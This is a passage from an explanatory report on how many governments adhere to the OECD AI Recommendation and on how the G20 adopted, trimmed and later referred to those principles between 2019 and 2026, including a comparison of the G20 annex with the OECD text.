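Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine joined between May 2019 and December 2023. Egypt and Ukraine already had close ties to the OECD. Its Council had invited Egypt in February 2019 to work out a Country Programme, a package of policy reviews and reforms, and Ukraine had had an action plan with the organisation since 2015. Colombia and Costa Rica, which had joined as non-members, became OECD members over the same period, but this did not change the total number of countries that had joined.

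Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025. Six years earlier it had shown little interest in OECD standards, having joined only six instruments with no requests pending. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) presented the move as part of a national effort to improve AI governance, led by the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority. The newspaper gave the Recommendation's aims as innovation and trust through responsible governance, while the OECD's own summary adds respect for human rights and democratic values. By then, the May 2024 revision had also put "democratic values" into the heading of principle 1.2. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, which is hard to reconcile with the "like-minded democracies" that Kratsios had described in 2019.

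Several totals are now in circulation, and they count different things.

| Total | Date | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | May 2019 | 36 members and six non-members |
| 46 | December 2023 | 38 members and eight non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine |
| 47 | January 2024 | The same 46 and the EU |
| 47 | June 2025 | The same 46 and Saudi Arabia, without the EU |
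| "10 non-OECD member states" | June 2025 | The eight non-members, Saudi Arabia and probably the EU |

The last figure comes from Saudi Gazette, which did not name the ten. The eight non-members that had joined by December 2023 and Saudi Arabia make nine. The tenth is most likely the EU, although it is not a state, but it could instead be a country that joined in the next eighteen months.

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum that joined forces with the OECD in 2024, has a separate membership. It also reached 46 members, in February 2026, but these include India, Senegal and Serbia, which had not accepted the Recommendation by December 2023.

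In 2026, the OECD's main web page on the subject, *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, attributed the Principles only to member countries and "a number of partners worldwide", which does not settle how many governments have adhered. The official record is the OECD's online Compendium of Legal Instruments, which lists the adherents to each text, according to Kooperation international's *OECD* entry. The OECD still had 38 members in 2026, which with the nine non-members known by name makes 47 governments, or 48 adherents if the OECD now counts the EU.

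## The G20's use of the text in Tsukuba and Osaka, June 2019

The G20 took up the OECD text in two steps. On 9 June 2019, eighteen days after the OECD Council acted, G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, attached the text's two main sections to a joint statement and called them the "G20 AI Principles". On 29 June, G20 leaders at the Osaka summit mentioned those principles in part of one sentence of their declaration. The notes that the OECD prints with the Recommendation mention only Osaka, although the ministers at Tsukuba had already drawn the G20 principles from the OECD text.

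### The ministers' statement

Three Japanese ministers chaired the Tsukuba meeting: Hiroshige Seko for economy, trade and industry, Masatoshi Ishida for internal affairs and communications, and Taro Kono for foreign affairs. According to the joint statement of the G20 (2019), its trade ministers and digital economy ministers had never met together before. Every G20 member attended, along with nine guest countries and several international organisations, including the OECD.

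The statement has separate parts for trade and the digital economy, and the passage on AI is in the digital ministers' part. In four paragraphs they promised "an enabling environment for human-centered AI", with particular attention to small firms, and listed risks such as job changes, loss of privacy and new digital divides. In the main sentence they committed to a human-centred approach to AI, "guided by the G20 AI Principles", and added that these "are non-binding". They had to state this because the G20 has no legal categories. The OECD text contains no such disclaimer because its legal category already establishes that it is non-binding.

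The AI passage in the ministers' statement appears alongside Japan's own policy ideas. The ministers wrote that they shared the idea of a "human-centered future society", which the Japanese government promotes at home as "Society 5.0", a plan to achieve growth and solve social problems by merging the physical and virtual worlds. The preceding paragraphs cover "data free flow with trust", Japan's proposal for moving data across borders under rules that everyone can trust. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had previewed the proposal at Davos in January, and *Japan, G20 Shine Spotlight on Digital Trade*, a post on the technology industry blog Project DISCO, treats it as the centre of Japan's digital agenda for the year. The AI principles probably took less effort than the data proposal, since the OECD had already written them.

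### The annex compared with the OECD text

The ministers kept all of the numbered principles and recommendations and almost nothing else.

| Part of the OECD Recommendation | In the G20 annex? |
|---|---|
| Preamble | No |
| Clause I: five definitions | No |
| Clauses II and III: governments and AI actors should promote and implement the principles | No |
| Clause IV: the principles form a whole | No |
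| Section 1: principles 1.1 to 1.5 | Yes |
| Clause V: governments should implement Section 2, with special attention to smaller firms | No |
| Section 2: recommendations 2.1 to 2.5 | Yes |
| Clauses VI to VIII: publicity, new adherents, the committee's tasks | No |

In Sections 1 and 2, the G20 and OECD texts differ only in spelling, hyphens and punctuation. The G20 text has the American forms of "centred", "labour" and "programmes" but keeps the OECD's "co-operation" in two headings, above paragraphs that now have "cooperate". According to a footnote, the annex "draws from" the OECD text, which understates how closely the two match. The Japanese translation in Ibaraki Prefecture's *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合* (2020), the host region's record of the meeting, is more exact. It translates the English statement's "drawn from" with a word that normally means "quoted". It also renders the vague "capacity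 for human determination" in principle 1.2 as leaving room for people to make the final decision.

Removing the clauses around the two sections changed what governments had agreed to do. Most of Section 1 describes how AI actors should behave, and under clause II of the OECD version, governments should "promote and implement" these principles. The annex omits that clause, so it gives governments no task under Section 1. It also omits the instruction to monitor implementation and report within five years, and the G20 had no committee or permanent staff to do this work.

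Some of the omitted OECD material reappears in another form in the ministers' statement. The OECD asked governments to pay special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises. The ministers mentioned these firms in their paragraph on innovation, but reserved "special attention" for international co-operation and the inclusion of developing countries and underrepresented groups. This emphasis suits the G20's membership better than the OECD's. The G20's passage on AI has no equivalent of the OECD preamble's references to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to existing laws that apply to AI.

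### "Supports" and "takes note of"

The annex has one new sentence, at the top, in which the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1 and "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2.

Supporting a text means agreeing with it, while taking note of it, in diplomatic drafting, means acknowledging that it exists without approving or rejecting it. In the trade part of the Tsukuba statement, for example, ministers "take note of" a set of proposals from business "while recognizing different national views" on them. The G20 governments therefore agreed with the principles for AI actors but took no position on the recommendations to governments, which cover research funding, regulation, help for workers and international co-operation. The ministers also described Section 2 cautiously, as "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

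Neither the ministers' statement nor the leaders' declaration shows who asked for "takes note of". Thirteen of the G20's nineteen member countries had accepted Section 2 in full in May, so the request more likely came from one of the other six. They had some reason to make it, because none of them belonged to the OECD and recommendation 2.5, which the annex reproduces unchanged, says governments should work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora". It is also possible that a government that had accepted the recommendations in Paris did not want the G20 to repeat them with the same force.

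### Terms without definitions

The annex uses "AI system", "AI actors", "stakeholders", "AI knowledge" and "AI system lifecycle" without defining them. This matters most for "AI actors", which the OECD defines to include any organisation that deploys or operates AI. That definition covers a police force using face recognition as well as the company that built the software. A government reading only the annex could decide that the term means companies, and that the duty to respect human rights in principle 1.2 does not apply to its own agencies. Principle 1.4 calls for risk management in "each phase" of the lifecycle, but a developer without the OECD's list of phases could leave out data collection.

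A government could also decide that an older or simpler program, such as one that scores benefit applicants by fixed rules, is not an AI system. The OECD's definition would not settle every such case, but critics can use it to challenge the decision.

The omission has probably done little harm. No court will apply a non-binding annex, and the footnote refers readers to the OECD text for the definitions. The omission also had an unintended advantage, because the G20 had no definition to replace when the OECD decided in 2023 to update its own.

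### The six governments that were new to the text

Thirteen G20 countries had already accepted the Recommendation: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union, the G20's twentieth member, had backed it without becoming an adherent. The new supporters at Tsukuba were therefore China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

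This was a substantial gain for a text that had until then come from the OECD and a few countries hoping to join the organisation. The six included China and India, the world's two most populous countries, and China was the main rival of the United States in AI. But the six accepted a shorter text, in a forum that would not check what they did with it. They did not become adherents to the Recommendation, and only Saudi Arabia is known to have done so since, in 2025.

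The most surprising words the G20 accepted are in principle 1.2, which says AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The annex keeps this phrase in Section 1, which the G20 "supports". Neither the ministers' statement nor the leaders' declaration records how China, Russia or Saudi Arabia explained their agreement to it. Agreement may have been easier because the duty falls on AI actors, whom the annex does not define, and because the annex is non-binding. The ministers also left the phrase out of their own four paragraphs on AI, which refer to "ethical issues" and "wider societal values" but do not mention human rights or democracy.

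### The leaders' declaration in Osaka

The G20 leaders met on 28 and 29 June. In paragraph 12 of their declaration (G20, 2019), they promise to keep people at the centre of their approach to AI and "welcome" the G20 AI Principles, which they call non-binding and trace to the OECD Recommendation. The declaration does not attach the annex again, but in paragraph 8 the leaders also welcome the ministers' whole statement.

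The leaders "welcome" the AI principles, a weaker verb than the "endorse" they use elsewhere in the same declaration. They endorse principles for investment in quality infrastructure, which they call "our common strategic direction and high aspiration", as well as principles for protecting whistleblowers, a set of policy priorities on ageing and a work programme on international tax. They also welcome a compendium of good practices against corruption in infrastructure.

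The leaders also linked the approach less closely to the principles than the ministers had. The ministers' approach was "guided by" the principles, whereas the leaders committed to the approach and welcomed the principles in a separate clause. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that catalogues summit promises, seems to have noticed the difference, since it counts the human-centred approach as one of the Osaka commitments but puts the clause about the principles in square brackets.

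Paragraph 12 of the Osaka declaration, which all G20 leaders accepted, opens with support for regulatory approaches that are "agile, flexible, and adapted to the digital era". The AI principles are mentioned two sentences away. Kratsios had read the word "flexible" into the OECD text in May.

### How officials and later writers described the result

Gurría addressed the leaders during their session on the digital economy. According to the OECD's press release (OECD, 2019), he welcomed their "endorsement" of the principles and told them they were backing AI that puts people first and respects "ethical and democratic values". The leaders had not used the verb "endorse" for AI, and their paragraph on AI does not mention democratic values, though the annex does. He also said the principles complemented Abe's data initiative. In the same release, the OECD understated its own role by describing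 the G20 text as "based largely on consultations" it had led, although Sections 1 and 2 were its own wording.

For Japan, the clearest evidence is the statement from the meeting its three ministers chaired, which presents the principles as one element of a human-centred digital society. This matches the plan Vice-Minister Watanabe announced in Paris in May.

Other sources described the G20's action more loosely. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* correctly credits the ministers, but "endorse" fits only Section 1. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) wrote of the Osaka declaration that the principles "are endorsed", but noted that the leaders had not discussed their content. The OECD's magazine used "affirmed" in its headline (OECD, 2019). Six years later, a South African chair referred to principles "adopted in 2019".

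"Adopted" is defensible for the ministers, who issued the annex as part of their statement, but it obscures that they only took note of half of it. For the leaders, "welcomed" is accurate, and the OECD uses it in the notes to the Recommendation. The OECD's press office apparently used looser wording than its lawyers, as it had in May with "signed up to".

### Agreement on AI, disagreement on trade

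The ministers found it much easier to agree on AI than on trade. According to a Kyodo report of 8 June, quoted in CAIDP's *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*, they agreed on the AI principles but still faced talks "likely to highlight divisions" over reform of the World Trade Organization.

The trade part of the ministers' statement uses phrases such as "many members affirm" and "many of us highlighted", which signal that others did not. The chairs put the sharpest disagreements into a separate statement of their own, which Ibaraki Prefecture printed. They reported that many ministers had "serious concerns" about trade tensions. They also reported that a "wide majority" wanted to extend an international forum on excess steelmaking capacity, but a few members said it had achieved its objective and should expire, and insisted on "full consensus as per G20 practice".

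The leaders did not resolve this in Osaka. They asked the relevant ministers to find a consensus on the steel forum by the autumn. They called for "free" and "fair" trade but did not mention protectionism, as Turkey's Directorate of Communications noted in *G20 Leaders’ Summit Declaration issued*. On climate, the United States repeated its decision to leave the Paris Agreement, while the other nineteen members reaffirmed their commitment to it.

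Under the consensus rule, a few members could hold up the steel forum, so one government could presumably have kept the AI annex out of the statement, and none did. But much less was at stake in the annex, which required no government to change a law, spend money or report to anyone. Closing or extending the steel forum affected an industry with existing plants and jobs, and several governments were in a tariff dispute at the time. The same contrast had appeared at the OECD in May.

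### The G20 ministers' declaration of 2020

Saudi Arabia held the G20 presidency in 2020 and invited the OECD to help as a "knowledge partner". On 22 July the digital ministers of the G20 (2020) declared that they "support the G20 AI Principles", and mentioned both Section 1 and Section 2 after the word "including". The wording is ambiguous, and "including" might refer to the OECD's principles instead of the G20's. An annex to the declaration removes most of the doubt, since it mentions "the five recommendations for policy included in the G20 AI Principles". So within fourteen months the G20 had moved from noting the policy recommendations, as it did in Tsukuba, to supporting them.

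The ministers also went further than in 2019 by writing "we each commit to advance" the principles, although "in accordance with national priorities". They included human rights in their list of things that AI might affect, which the Tsukuba ministers had not done.

The 2020 annex is the closest the G20 came to replacing the monitoring it had removed. With the OECD's help, the Saudi presidency asked countries for examples of policies that advanced the principles and sorted the answers under the ten headings. The list includes ethics guidelines and self-assessment tools for organisations under fairness, and funding programmes and centres of excellence under research. However, countries chose their own examples, and a policy could qualify if it merely had "the effect of" advancing a principle. According to the annex, few of the policies had existed long enough to evaluate, and including a policy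 did not mean other members endorsed it.

### The OECD's revisions and the unchanged G20 annex

The OECD and G20 texts were nearly identical in 2019, but the OECD has since revised its text, which now differs from the G20 annex on several points of substance. In November 2023 the OECD Council replaced the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The new definition adds "content" to the list of outputs and allows for systems that keep changing after deployment. In May 2024 ministers revised the principles themselves.

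| Subject | G20 annex, 2019 | OECD text since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Not mentioned | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI", while respecting free expression |
| Stopping a harmful system | Not mentioned | People should be able to override, repair or safely decommission it, "as appropriate" |
| Misuse | Systems should stay safe under "foreseeable use or misuse" | Safeguards should also address intentional misuse and uses outside the intended purpose |
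| Explaining an outcome | AI actors should enable people to understand it | Information on how the system reached it is due "where feasible and useful" |
| Environment | "protecting natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" as a goal |
| Regulation | Governments should review and adapt their rules | They should also make their rules work together across borders |

Most of these changes add duties, but the one on explanation weakens the 2019 wording. A company that finds it impractical to explain its model's decisions has a stronger justification for not doing so under the current OECD text than under the G20 text, though the G20 text also allows for "the state of art".

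The G20 does not appear to have updated its annex. In September 2025 the chair of South Africa's AI task force still referred to the principles "adopted in 2019" and mentioned no later version (G20, *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation*, 2025). Fourteen G20 countries, counting Saudi Arabia, therefore adhere to an OECD text that differs from the one they support in the G20. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa accepted the older wording and are not known to have accepted a later one.

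The South African chair's statement also gave the principles a modest place. It first welcomes two United Nations resolutions on AI, then acknowledges UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and, at the end of the same sentence, the G20's own principles. It thanks the OECD for its help but does not mention the OECD Recommendation. The leaders supported the principles more strongly in Johannesburg that November. According to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*, they "reaffirmed" the principles and recalled commitments from their summits in New Delhi and Rio de Janeiro.

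The United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, has focused on limiting regulation. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press members not to create new oversight bodies. The next day, technology ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on a consensus statement (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). The statement covers AI, research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026). It also warns against overly strict rules for emerging technologies, according to a report by the Thai news outlet RYT9, *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*.

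The short summaries of the Chapel Hill statement do not mention the 2019 principles, so it is unclear whether the ministers referred to them. The ministers could have cited them without contradiction, because under recommendation 2.3 governments should adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition". The leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).
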